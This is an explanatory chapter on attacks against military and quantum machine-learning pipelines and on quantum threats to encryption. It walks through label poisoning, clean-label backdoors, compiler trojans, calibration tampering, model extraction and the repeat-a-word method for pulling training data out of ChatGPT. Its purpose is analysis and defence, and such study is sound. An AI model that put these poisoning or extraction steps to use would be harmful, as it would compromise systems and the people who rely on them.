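If *μ* is 1% and *R* is 50%, the logarithm is about 6, so *ε*² has to stay below 24/*d*. Adding ten qubits multiplies *d* by 1,024 and divides the tolerable distance by 32. With only nine qubits, the altered state at this limit still overlaps the original by about 99.995%, according to Liu and Wittek's conversion.

A small change to a quantum state can change how a model classifies it because of a geometric effect called concentration of measure. On a globe, a band that reaches 6% of the radius above and below the plane of the equator covers 6% of the surface. A nine-qubit state has 512 amplitudes, each made up of two real numbers, so it is a point on a sphere in 1,024 dimensions, where the same band covers nearly 95% of the surface. If the equator is the boundary between "tank" and "lorry", almost every randomly chosen state is close to it, and a small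 change is enough to move the state across it.

Liu and Wittek also considered a user, C, that has no quantum computer and must ask B to prepare its states. C wants to check that B hasn't tampered with them. The number of copies C must test grows at least as fast as *d*⁴. For nine qubits, the error rates above and a 10% chance that the check fails, their formula gives nearly 5 billion copies. Such checks could erase any speed advantage a quantum computer had over an ordinary one.

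However, the theorem assumes that the inputs are random quantum states, and pictures of vehicles are far from random. *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* (West, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) points out that meaningful data fill only a small part of the space of states, where points need not lie close to the decision boundary. *Robust in Practice* (Liao, Convy and colleagues, 2020) also examines the question for real classification tasks. With angle encoding on nine qubits, for instance, each image is reduced to nine numbers, although the state has many more amplitudes. An enemy who repaints a launcher can produce only states that encode some image, but an intruder in B's data centre could produce others.

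So the theorem doesn't settle how fragile a quantum vehicle detector would be, and we need tests to find out. Nowmi, Lopez and colleagues (2025) report the broadest recent set in *SoK*. They simulated nine-qubit classifiers with 2 to 50 layers of adjustable gates. They used MNIST, a dataset of images of the ten handwritten digits, and AZ-Class, a dataset of Android malware of 23 types. The attacker had full knowledge of the model and could shift each input value by up to *ε*.

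At *ε* = 0.01, the ordinary neural network kept 98% of its accuracy on the digits. The two-layer quantum models kept about half with angle encoding and less than a third with amplitude encoding. On the malware, a quantum model sometimes kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary network. Under the stronger of the two attacks, at *ε* = 0.10, the ordinary network kept 10% and the two-layer angle-encoded model kept 31%.

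Those percentages make the quantum model look better than it is, because it had less accuracy to lose. Its accuracy on malware data fell from 50% to about 15% under attack, while the ordinary network's fell from 96% to about 10%. Neither would be useful at that level. The comparison is also loose because the ordinary network received the full data and the quantum model received a compressed version, so a shift of 0.10 was not an equivalent change for both.

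### Poisoning before and after encoding

An attacker can poison a quantum model's training data by replacing a share of the examples or by altering the quantum state that represents them, a distinction made in *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries* (2017). When C's contractor labels a launcher "lorry", the data is wrong before it is encoded. If an intruder in B's data centre instead changes the encoding program so that it swaps the two numbers in our example, the state becomes 0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩. C's image and its label are still correct, so an audit of the frames would not reveal the attack.

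B could not check the state with a single measurement, because a measurement gives one 0 or 1 and destroys the rest of the information. B would have to prepare and measure many copies. In practice, it is easier to inspect the encoding program, which is an ordinary file on an ordinary computer. This helps only if the intruder has not also tampered with the machine that carries out the program's instructions.

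Some experiments alter the data between these points. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) flips labels in the training data, but runs its evasion attacks after software has compressed and rescaled the network traffic, so they change the rotation angles directly. A real intruder who controlled only the traffic would have to find traffic that produced those angles, which is harder and may be impossible.

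Its label-flipping test is more realistic. The attacker is a malicious data supplier who knows nothing about the model and relabels 5%, 10% or 15% of the recorded attacks as harmless. The experimenters flip the labels before setting data aside for validation, so the defender has no clean examples for choosing between models. Testing on frames from the allies' poisoned pool had the same weakness.

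### QUID

Quantum Indiscriminate Data Poisoning, or QUID, flips labels in the ordinary training data and uses the quantum encoding to choose the most damaging false label. The attacker needs to know how the encoding works but nothing else about the model. In the procedure, reprinted in *Quantum Error Propagation* (2024), the attacker divides the data into a part to leave unchanged and a part to poison, encodes both, and measures how far each state in the second part is from every class in the first.

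Suppose a tank image is our point (0.6, 0.8), amplitude-encoded, and that typical tanks are at (0.8, 0.6), launchers at (0, 1) and lorries at (1, 0). The distance between two states is √(2(1 − *F*)), where *F* is their overlap, found by multiplying the matching amplitudes, adding the results and squaring the total. The image is 0.40 from the tanks, 0.85 from the launchers and 1.13 from the lorries, so QUID gives it the label of the farthest class, "lorry". The attacker can work this out without training a model, unlike in the optimised poisoning described earlier.

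Nowmi and colleagues adapted QUID to their classifiers, using 7,000 training images of digits. They also tried a defence called Q-Detection, which gives less weight to examples that look poisoned. The table shows the accuracy of ten-layer circuits without noise. I calculated these figures from their ratios. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Labels poisoned | Angle encoding | With Q-Detection | Amplitude encoding | With Q-Detection |
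|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | – | 61% | – |
| 10% | 45% | 42% | 38% | 46% |
| 30% | 11% | 26% | 13% | 24% |
| 50% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 12% |

With 30% of the labels poisoned, both models were barely better than guessing, and Q-Detection recovered part of the lost performance. It had no effect at 50%, and at 10% it slightly worsened the angle-encoded model's performance.

Nowmi and colleagues also simulated noise, with a 1% error rate on gates, and concluded that it weakened QUID against amplitude encoding. QUID did do less damage in relative terms. With half the labels poisoned, the ten-layer model kept 71% of its accuracy with noise, against 19% without. But the noise wasn't much of a defence, because it had already cut the unpoisoned model's accuracy to 16%. Poisoning then reduced this to just under 12%, the same as in the noiseless test.

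### Do quantum models resist poisoning?

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Superior resilience to poisoning and amenability to unlearning in quantum machine learning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained a simulated 10-qubit model and a small ordinary neural network to tell the digit 1 from the digit 9, using 250 images of each, and flipped a growing share of the labels at random. The ordinary network got steadily worse, while the quantum model stayed accurate on new images until about half the labels were false, when its accuracy collapsed. They found the same pattern with a 12-qubit model trained to distinguish two phases of a chain of magnetic particles.

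Their explanation is that the ordinary network memorises the false labels while the quantum model ignores them. To show how this might work, they compared the smallest possible versions of each. Let *p* be the model's probability that an example belongs to class 1, and *y* its label, 0 or 1. The curvature of the error, which says how sharply the error rises as the parameter moves, is

ordinary neuron: *x*² *p*(1 − *p*)

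single qubit: *p*(1 − *p*) sin²(π*x* + *θ*) − (*p* − *y*) cos(π*x* + *θ*).

An example's contribution to the curvature can never be negative in the ordinary neuron, but it can be in the qubit model. If π*x* + *θ* is 0, the qubit model gives *p* = 0.73. A correct label of 1 then contributes a curvature of 0.27, and a false label of 0 contributes −0.73. False labels can therefore offset the curvature from other examples in the qubit model, whereas they only add to it in the ordinary neuron. In the full-sized models, making 20% to 40% of the labels false increased the ordinary network's curvature roughly a hundredfold and left the quantum model's about the same.

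This mechanism is interesting, but it isn't obviously quantum. The second expression comes from passing the data through a cosine, which doesn't require a quantum computer. An ordinary neuron with a cosine in the same place would have the same curvature. The cosine also caps the one-qubit model's confidence at 73%, so the model can't fit a false label very closely even if training pushes it to. A fairer test would compare the quantum model with an ordinary one under similar restrictions.

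Nowmi and colleagues agree with Chen and Zhang about random label flips. When half the digit labels were flipped, the accuracy of their ordinary network fell from 97% to about 48%, while that of the best quantum model, with amplitude encoding and 50 layers, fell only from 93% to about 90%. They attribute the quantum models' resilience partly to low starting accuracy, which can't explain the result for a model that starts at 93%, and partly to compression, which discards details that a model might otherwise memorise.

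The difference is in how the attacker chooses the labels. If half the images of a 3 get random false labels, spread evenly over the nine other digits, "3" is still about nine times as common as any other label for those images. A model that follows the most common label will do well. With only two classes, the most common label is correct until half the labels are false, which is where Chen and Zhang's model collapsed. No method could do better without other information.

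QUID, by contrast, gives similar images the same false label. It may also give many classes the same label. If every poisoned digit except the 1s were relabeled "1", poisoning 30% of the data would make "1" about a third of all labels, and a weak model might well default to predicting it. This is a guess at the cause, but it would explain why QUID does so much harm while most labels are still correct.

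The two teams therefore tested different things. Random label flips resemble careless labelling, which quantum models may well tolerate, whereas QUID resembles sabotage by someone who knows the encoding. In an alliance, every partner that prepares data for the model would probably know it. QUID would be hard to hide, though, because poisoning 10% of the allies' pool of 100,000 frames would take 10,000 false labels, and any test on clean data would show the drop in accuracy.

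A backdoor would be harder to notice. Nowmi and colleagues tested a clean-label backdoor, in which the attacker trains a substitute model to find a trigger that works on the real one. With 10% of images poisoned, the lowest ratio tested, the trigger sent 96% of digit images to the attacker's chosen class in the 50-layer amplitude-encoded model, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. For malware, the figure was 64%. The same model had withstood random label flips, so resistance to them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

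Chen and Zhang also tested whether models could be repaired after training on data with 30% false labels. Their quantum model recovered well with methods that need less computation than retraining from scratch, but the ordinary network did not. However, they knew exactly which examples were false, while allies who have just discovered a break-in may need months to find that out.

### Quantum methods as a defence

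Q-Detection is a QML method designed to protect ordinary models, an example of the defensive use of QML for which Australia has hired CSIRO. He, Lin and colleagues (*Q-Detection*, 2025) poisoned a set of 39,209 images of German traffic signs and tried to pick out 4,000 clean ones to train an ordinary image classifier.

Q-Detection relies on the fact that a model trained mainly on clean examples makes larger errors on poisoned ones. A small network uses the error for each image to assign it a weight, near 1 if the image seems clean and near 0 if it seems poisoned. The classifier then learns mostly from images with high weights, its errors become a better guide to which images are poisoned, and the small network adjusts the weights again. The quantum part is training the small network, which He and colleagues turn into a problem of setting many on-off switches to minimise a single quantity.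 Quantum annealers, a specialised type of quantum computer, are built to solve such problems.

The tests of Q-Detection, a method for selecting clean training images, mostly used simulated quantum hardware. With 5,000 simulated qubits, it selected no poisoned images under any of the attacks. With 500, it handled flipped labels but failed against heavier backdoor attacks. When 10% of the images carried one common type of backdoor, the selection from the simulated annealer contained 3.3 times as many poisoned images as a random selection. With 20 qubits, it contained about nine times as many. Meta-Sift, an existing method for ordinary computers, selected no poisoned images in any of the tests.

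Q-Detection's remaining possible advantage is speed. Meta-Sift took about 3 minutes, while Q-Detection took 69, nearly all of it spent simulating the quantum part. He et al. estimate that real quantum hardware would run that part a thousand times faster, reducing the total to 2.17 minutes. However, the calculation requires 3,568 calls to the quantum computer. An extra communication delay of 14 milliseconds per call would eliminate the advantage, and a one-second delay per call would add about an hour.

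Other researchers have tried to guarantee that a quantum model will withstand small changes to its state. If two states are nearly identical, no measurement can reliably tell them apart, so a small change in the state can only slightly change the output probabilities. Physicists measure the difference between two states on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable), and no output probability can change by more than this difference. The one-qubit model described at the start gave the tank a 74% probability of being military. To push that below 50%, an attacker would have to move the state by at least 0.24. Li and Deng (2021), in *Recent advances for quantum classifiers*, describe a tighter version of this guarantee. It protects confident answers far better than doubtful ones, and it assumes that the machine runs the circuit the owner intended.

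### Compilers, shared machines and calibration

*Entangled Threats* (Debus, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2025) maps the ways into a system that uses a quantum processor over a network. The team included staff from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and an Austrian maker of quantum computers. The paper organises published attacks into a kill chain, a list of the stages an intruder passes through, from scouting to the final damage. Defenders use such lists to find the earliest point at which they could stop an attack.

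C's circuit first passes through a compiler, which translates it into the gates that B's machine can perform and assigns each step to particular qubits. Someone who controls the compiler can add gates. QTrojan, a published attack, places them before and after the encoding step. The circuit behaves normally until the attacker switches these gates on, at which point they wipe out the encoded data and force the qubits into a chosen state. Retraining on clean data does not remove these gates, because they are part of the circuit and not of what it has learned.

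The QTrojan paper reports complete success on tasks with two and four classes. Nowmi and colleagues could not get the attack to work on ten digits, where it sent at most 21% of examples to the chosen class, or on 23 kinds of malware, where it sent at most 7%. For a model that only has to separate tanks from lorries, the QTrojan result may be the better guide. Nowmi and colleagues also describe compiler attacks that become active only on real hardware, so C would miss them if it tested its circuit in a simulator before sending it to B.

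The machine also needs calibration data, which set the strength of the control pulse for a given rotation. Debus and colleagues list an insider who alters the calibration routines as a possible attacker. In the one-qubit model, the tank's total rotation is 2.07. If the insider made every rotation a quarter too small, the probability of "military" would drop from 74% to 49%, and the model would miss the tank but still classify the lorry as civilian. The attack would leave the images, labels and trained angle unchanged. Hardware drifts anyway, so the operators might put the error down to wear and simply recalibrate.

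If B's machine runs jobs for several users at once, the jobs can affect each other through crosstalk, the unwanted influence of one qubit on its neighbours. A user with access to nearby qubits could infer from these disturbances when another user's circuit is running and something about its structure. The user could then design a backdoor to fit that circuit's layout. Debus and colleagues also describe a user who floods the machine with noisy jobs to degrade everyone else's results. An alliance could prevent most of these attacks by running one job at a time, but this would leave expensive hardware partly idle.

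This list can easily sound more alarming than it is. Debus and colleagues complain that research on individual attacks often relies on unrealistic assumptions about what an attacker can do, and their own work organises that research rather than attacking a working system. Someone with full control of B's compiler could also do a great deal of damage to an ordinary model. Quantum hardware adds a particular difficulty because C has less experience of how it normally behaves and no easy way to inspect a state while the machine is working on it.

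### Hiding the work from the machine's owner

Blind quantum computing partly protects partner C when it has to use partner B's quantum processor. It lets C run a circuit there without revealing the data, the circuit or the result to B. C needs a small device that can prepare single qubits and a link that can carry them to B intact.

In the one-qubit model, C wants a total rotation of 2.07. It rotates a qubit by a secret random angle *r*, sends it to B, and tells B to rotate it by 2.07 − *r*. C also tosses a coin and, if it comes up heads, adds half a turn, which swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1. B sees a qubit in an unknown state, an instruction that looks random, and a result that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only C knows whether to reverse the result. Larger circuits use the same method on many linked qubits, with C adjusting its instructions as the results come in.

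Blindness alone does not stop B from returning wrong answers. Some versions therefore mix in test calculations whose results C already knows. B can't tell the tests from the real work, so if it cheats often, C will probably catch it. With enough tests, C would also detect a bad calibration.

The method requires more qubits and messages, and it adds opportunities for error on hardware that already makes too many. It does not protect against poisoned frames, because C would hide its own bad data along with the good, and B can still switch the machine off. It would also prevent B from checking what C is running, much as secure aggregation prevents partners from checking each other's updates.

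### Would allies need the quantum processor at all?

These extra risks might be worth taking if quantum models did something useful that ordinary ones can't. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (Razavi-Far, Meymani and colleagues, 2026) reports that models combining quantum and ordinary parts have improved performance on particular tasks in controlled settings, but that the advantages depend heavily on context. Chen and Zhang suggest that the first practical benefit may be resistance to bad data, with any large increase in speed coming later.

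The tests by Nowmi and colleagues give little reason to expect quantum models to be more accurate on ordinary data. Their ordinary network scored 97% on the digits and 96% on the malware, while the best quantum models, without noise, scored 93% and 67%. They attribute the gap to the compression that nine qubits require rather than to any basic weakness of quantum learning. That is plausible for angle encoding, which left only nine numbers per image, but less convincing for amplitude encoding, which kept 512 numbers from each 784-pixel image. They didn't train the ordinary network on the same compressed data, so whether compression explains the gap remains open.

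Noise is a bigger obstacle for now. With a simulated 1% error rate, the accuracy of their best digit model fell from 93% to about 10%, no better than guessing. Razavi-Far and colleagues put typical qubit error rates between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, so better hardware would help. But larger circuits also run into barren plateaus, where the slopes that training depends on shrink exponentially as qubits are added. If each extra qubit halved the slope, measuring it with the same relative precision would take four times as many runs, so ten extra qubits would require about a million times as many.

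These experiments are small enough to simulate on ordinary computers. A nine-qubit state has 512 amplitudes, which a phone could store. A 30-qubit state needs about 17 gigabytes, while a 50-qubit state needs 18 million gigabytes. If a nine-qubit model proved good at spotting launchers, A, B and C could each simulate it on their own computers. They would not have to share a processor, so there would be no crosstalk and no calibration data to protect. QUID would still work on the simulated model, since Nowmi and colleagues ran all their tests on ordinary computers.

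## How allied secrets could be stolen, now or later

An attacker using QUID has to know how the allies encode their data, and one planting a clean-label backdoor needs a good imitation of their model. A spy could supply both. Espionage against an AI pipeline means stealing training data, model parameters, outputs or test results from it. The theft doesn't change how the model works, so the allies may not notice it for years.

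### What a spy would want

An enemy that stole the training data could work out from A's frames where the aircraft flew and how sharp their cameras are, and from the labels which launchers A's analysts had recognised. With the parameters, it could run the model itself on pictures of its own vehicles, trying different camouflage patterns until the model missed them. The outputs, such as symbols on a map, go out of date fastest, but for a day or two they reveal what the allies know and perhaps what they are about to attack.

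Test results take up the least space and may be the most useful to an enemy. Suppose a report by B's engineers records that the model finds 92% of launchers in the open but only 40% of those under white netting, and that the engineers investigate a new version only if its accuracy drops by more than half a percentage point. An enemy who steals the report can prepare an evasion attack by buying white nets. The enemy could also poison the model without prompting an investigation, by keeping the drop in accuracy within half a point. The 500 marked images in the earlier example lowered accuracy by only a tenth of a point, so the enemy could add more.

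If the spy also copied the test images, the enemy could put a backdoor into an imitation of the model, run the allies' test on it, and adjust the backdoor until the imitation passed. Changing passwords after the theft would not help, because the report stays useful to the enemy until the engineers fix the weaknesses it describes.

The best-documented thefts from allied forces involve aircraft data, network diagrams and intelligence reports, not AI, but they are still good evidence of how a spy might reach a pipeline.

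### Suppliers, network equipment and trusted links

In July 2016 an intruder got into the network of an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees. Australia's signals intelligence agency did not find out until November. The Australian Cyber Security Centre disclosed the breach in its threat report, ACSC (2017), and one of the investigators then described it at a conference. The intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, a guided bomb and several navy ships. According to Technology Decisions' *'Alf' stole 30 GB of sensitive military data*, none of it was classified, but it included a detailed diagram of a new ship.

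The hacked Australian firm was "four levels of subcontracting down" from the main contractors, and the intruder had unrestricted access to its systems, iTnews reported. Investigators suspected a state or a similarly capable group, but the defence industry minister said only that it could have been a state or somebody else, as quoted in Graham Cluley's *F-35 fighter jet secrets stolen from Australian defence contractor in ‘extensive’ hack*.

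The AUKUS partners later ran their shared sonar software on the P-8 aircraft. In an AI pipeline, the nearest equivalent of that small firm is the company C pays to label its images. That company has to hold the frames to label them.

The Dutch defence ministry had stronger defences, but an intruder got in through one of them. *Ministry of Defence of the Netherlands uncovers COATHANGER* (2024), an advisory from the country's two intelligence services, MIVD and AIVD, describes Chinese malware written for FortiGate devices, which protect networks from intruders on the internet. The malware gave its operators remote control of the device. They used it in 2023 on a network for unclassified research and development, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers breached 20K+ FortiGate systems worldwide in Coathanger campaign*. Engineers may well start an AI project on a network like this before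 anyone decides how secret the project should be.

The ministry suffered little damage because it had already separated this network from its others, which kept *q* low in the earlier formula for connected partners. But the campaign was much larger than the Dutch services had first thought. Dutch News' *Chinese Fortigate hack was much bigger* (2024) reports that the hackers gained access to some 20,000 systems in 2022 and 2023. They infected 14,000 devices before the manufacturer, Fortinet, announced the flaw. Their targets included dozens of Western governments and many defence companies, according to The Record's *Dutch intelligence says Chinese hacking campaign ‘more extensive’ than previously known*.

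A trusted link between networks can also give an intruder information about the network at the other end. From March to December 2024, a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon had extensive access to the network of one American state's Army National Guard. NBC News reported the breach in July 2025, citing a Department of Homeland Security memo. The hackers collected the network's configuration and its traffic with the Guard's networks in every other state and at least four territories. The department warned that this could help them break into those networks too, but there is no public evidence that they did. In the invented alliance, an intruder on C's server might find the credentials that C uses to upload frames to B.

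### Cloud engineers and insiders

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The engineers had no direct access, so they sent instructions to Americans with security clearances, called digital escorts, who entered them into the system. Many escorts lacked the skill to judge what the instructions would do, so they might not have recognised a command that copied data. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work.

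ProPublica found an exposure, but no public evidence shows that any of the engineers took anything. Allies who share a cloud have to trust its administrators as well as each other, because an administrator who can repair a training server can usually read what is on it.

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had legitimate access to classified documents, and from 2022 he posted some in chat groups on Discord, a platform popular with video gamers. Some concerned Ukraine's air defences, and others revealed what American intelligence had learned about friendly governments. His superiors had noticed him looking at intelligence he did not need for his job and had told him to stop. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

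A technician with similar access to a pipeline could steal the whole model. At two bytes per parameter, a language model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 gigabytes, less than the intruder took from the Australian firm. A vehicle detector for a small drone might be a hundredth the size of that language model.

In these cases, the intruders and Teixeira took files or traffic from ordinary computers rather than through a model, without needing to understand machine learning. An attacker could also extract secrets from a model by querying it repeatedly, but most of the evidence for this comes from researchers.

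### What a model gives away

Model extraction means reconstructing a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it many times. The simple model that separated lorries from tanks by engine brightness had only one parameter, its threshold. An attacker who knew that the threshold lay between 0.2 and 1.2 could ask about a vehicle in the middle of that range, see whether the answer was "lorry" or "tank", and discard half the range. Ten such questions would locate the threshold to within about 0.001.

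Extraction can be quicker if the model also reports how confident it is. A common type of model gives each feature *x* a weight *w*, adds everything up with a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability *p*. The attacker can reverse the conversion:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*.

Each question gives the attacker one equation with *n* + 1 unknowns, so *n* + 1 well-chosen questions reveal every parameter, or 513 questions for a model with 512 features. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016).

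Large networks are much harder to copy exactly. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than 20 dollars, but that layer holds only a small share of the parameters. An attacker can more easily copy a model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training another model on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The accusation comes from a competitor, and the target was a commercial service open to the public. On a classified network, even a small fraction of that traffic from one of C's accounts ought to attract attention.

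A drone that steers itself over the last stretch carries its model on board. An enemy who recovers the drone intact may be able to read the model's parameters from its memory, unless the makers have protected them. For these models, battlefield capture is probably a more serious risk than extraction through queries.

Membership inference tests whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they were trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the item was among them. The attacker must already have the item, which limits the method's use against a vehicle detector, because an enemy rarely has A's frames. But an enemy does have its own documents. If it suspected that one of the allies had stolen one of its war plans and trained a language model on it, it could measure the model's error on the plan's text. An unusually small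 error would indicate that the plan had leaked.

The attack is not very reliable on language models, so an enemy could hardly change its war plan on the result alone. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) tested demanding versions of the attack on models with up to a billion parameters. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack would correctly identify the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing.

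Recovering training data is more damaging because the attacker does not need to have it beforehand. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues described one method in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually produced other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about 200 dollars. The model was trained mostly on public pages, but one trained on secret reports could memorise passages from them in the same way.

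An image classifier's parameters can contain traces of the pictures it was trained on. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Vardi and colleagues recovered recognisable images from the parameters of small networks trained on a few hundred pictures. A detector trained on 100,000 frames would be a much harder target. Still, allies often exchange models because they are not allowed to exchange the data, and these experiments suggest that a model can contain some of that data. If A's frames are too secret to share with C, A should not assume that a model trained on them is safe to share.

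### Protecting quantum research

If B planned to install a quantum processor, a spy might start with the laboratory that designed it. The design would help someone plan the compiler or calibration attacks described earlier. It could also help a rival state build its own quantum computer, including one that breaks codes.

In the United States, an FBI-led group called the Quantum Information Science and Technology Counterintelligence Protection Team works with researchers to prevent this. ExecutiveGov reports that its members come from the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the departments of War and Homeland Security, among others. They look for an organisation's weak points, watch for signs of hacking or spying, and draw up a plan for its particular risks. Michael Massetti, the FBI section chief who leads the team, expects threats from spies and insiders, as well as attacks on buildings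 and staff. In an order of 22 June 2026, the president reaffirmed the FBI's lead and called for the team to expand.

Massetti argued that a foreign adversary might come to see a laboratory's work as a threat to its own existence and act accordingly. ExecutiveGov's account of his talk gives no figures for attempted thefts and no example of one the team prevented, so it is hard to judge how well the programme works. The team is also American, so a laboratory in Sydney or London whose work ended up in the same alliance would depend mainly on its own government for protection.

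### Harvest now, decrypt later

Allies encrypt the frames and models they send each other, so a thief who copies the traffic today gets only scrambled data. In a "harvest now, decrypt later" attack, the thief stores that data until a quantum computer can unscramble it.

The weak point is how the two sides agree on a key. Suppose A and C publicly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. A picks a secret number, 6, calculates 3⁶ = 729, and sends C the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 15. C picks its own secret number, 7, and sends A the remainder of 3⁷, which is 11. A then raises 11 to the power 6, C raises 15 to the power 7, and each takes the remainder after dividing by 17. Both get 8, the key they use to scramble the frames.

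An eavesdropper has seen 3, 17, 15 and 11, and because these numbers are small, it can find A's 6 by trying every power. No ordinary computer could finish that search with the enormous numbers in real use, but a large enough quantum computer could find the answer using Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. A newer version of the exchange, elliptic-curve cryptography, replaces the powers with steps between points on a curve, and Shor's algorithm breaks that too. In either case the eavesdropper would have the key, so it could unscramble the frames without breaking the cipher.

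Post-quantum cryptography replaces the current key exchange with one based on problems that researchers believe are hard even for quantum computers. It runs on ordinary computers, but it cannot protect traffic that someone recorded before the switch.

A rule usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca shows which data is exposed. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the allies need to change their encryption, and *z* the years until a code-breaking machine exists. Data is exposed if

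*x* + *y* > *z*.

Suppose the data must stay secret for 20 years, migration takes 5 and the machine arrives in 15. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 25 years, which is more than 15, so the data is exposed. A file that C sends today would be readable for the last 5 of its 20 years, and one sent just before migration ends would be readable for the last 10. Finishing the migration tomorrow would protect later files, but not the one C sent today.

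The table applies the rule to four invented examples, with 5 years for migration.

| What the allies send | Years it must stay secret | Longest exposure if the machine arrives in 15 years | If it arrives in 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a drone crew | A few days | None | None |
| Test report on a model they will soon replace | 3 | None | 1 year |
| Design of a sensor | 20 | 10 years | 18 years |
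| Sound recordings of their own submarines | 30 | 20 years | 28 years |

It therefore makes little difference to the drone crew when the machine arrives, and the submarine is exposed either way. A speaker at an event covered by AFCEA cautioned that moving all data to the new encryption may be too expensive or cumbersome. Judging by the table, allies could reduce that burden by setting priorities. They should start with data such as the submarine recordings, even though the drone frames may seem more urgent.

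A thief must also be able to record the traffic, as Salt Typhoon was in the National Guard's network. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA says that hostile actors are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. *NATO's Quantum Deadline Starts Before Q-Day*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, notes that no public evidence shows that anyone has captured a particular NATO archive this way. Traffic from some secret links would be useless to the thief, because officials distribute the keys in advance and the traffic contains no key exchange to break.

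### How soon could the machine exist?

Two studies from March 2026 sharply reduced the estimated size of a code-breaking quantum computer. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a standard 256-bit elliptic-curve key in minutes. Earlier estimates were nearly 20 times higher. Physical qubits make errors, so the machine combines many of them into each logical qubit, which is reliable enough for a long calculation. The attack needs about 1,200 logical qubits.

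The team, mainly from Google, published a cryptographic proof that the circuits exist, but not the circuits themselves. Others can check the proof without learning how the circuits work. Babbush and colleagues consider it prudent to stop publishing the details of better attacks, and the FBI's protection team also thinks this research needs guarding.

*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers a different kind of quantum computer, in which each qubit is a single atom held by laser light. The method packs many logical qubits into one block of atoms, so the machine needs far fewer physical qubits but runs much more slowly. A machine with about 26,000 atoms would break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in roughly 10 days. Breaking RSA, an older system with longer keys, would take about 102,000 atoms and 97 days.

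The 10-day estimate assumes that the machine can check for errors every millisecond, but a recent experiment needed several milliseconds. If each check took 5 milliseconds, the attack would take about 50 days. The largest machines of this kind have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms. Other experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms but have not yet computed with them. The authors all hold positions at Oratomic, a quantum computing company, so they have an interest in making such machines seem achievable, though they acknowledge that substantial engineering problems remain.

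The faster a machine can break keys, the more of a stolen archive a thief can read. Modern protocols create a new key for each connection, so a thief with 10,000 recorded connections has 10,000 keys to break. One machine would need 274 years at 10 days per key, or 69 days at 10 minutes per key. If the first machines are slow, their owners will have to choose a few recordings that seem worth decrypting, and most of the archive will remain unread for a long time.

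The estimates may keep falling. On 16 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude model had designed a circuit for the central step of the elliptic-curve attack. The circuit, which exists only as a design, uses 12% more qubits than the smallest earlier design but 17 times fewer gates, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next Surprise Attack May Arrive With A Valid Signature*.

GAO was more cautious on 6 October, reporting that experts think the probability that anyone will build a code-breaking machine in the next 10 years "is low", as quoted in The National's *US failure to prepare for rise of quantum computers could be 'catastrophic'* (2026). Most industry experts still expect one eventually, possibly as soon as the 2030s. In November 2024, GAO had cited predictions of 10 to 20 years. Estimates vary because nobody knows how quickly engineers will add qubits or how many the attack will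 need, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO* explains. The March studies changed only the estimated number of qubits needed.

The audit behind the October report covers February 2024 to September 2025, according to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says*, so the experts' view may predate the March studies. Even if the experts are right that the probability is low over 10 years, it could be higher over the 20 or 30 years that some data must stay secret.

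### Deadlines for changing the encryption

The main American deadlines come from the White House's executive order of 22 June 2026, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*. Federal agencies must adopt post-quantum methods for agreeing on keys in their most important systems by 31 December 2030, and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. Agencies had until 22 October 2026 to submit plans. Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity* reports that none of the 24 agencies GAO audited had tested the new encryption in its own systems. An official estimate puts the cost of changing priority systems at about $7.1 billion, much of it for replacing old equipment, according to MeriTalk's *GAO*.

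Those deadlines do not apply to national security systems, which would include much of the military AI in question. Under a separate policy, new commercial equipment for these systems must support quantum-resistant methods from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must retire older equipment that cannot run them, according to ExecutiveGov. A 2022 White House memorandum set 2035 as the target for the whole country to stop using vulnerable encryption, according to a conference presentation by Stern (2026). The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* covers weapons as well as office networks.

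The example's 5 years is close to the official American timetable, but War on the Rocks notes that such migrations have historically taken a decade or more, with weapons and satellites among the slowest. If migration takes 10 years (*y* = 10), data that must stay secret for 20 years could be exposed for up to 15 years.

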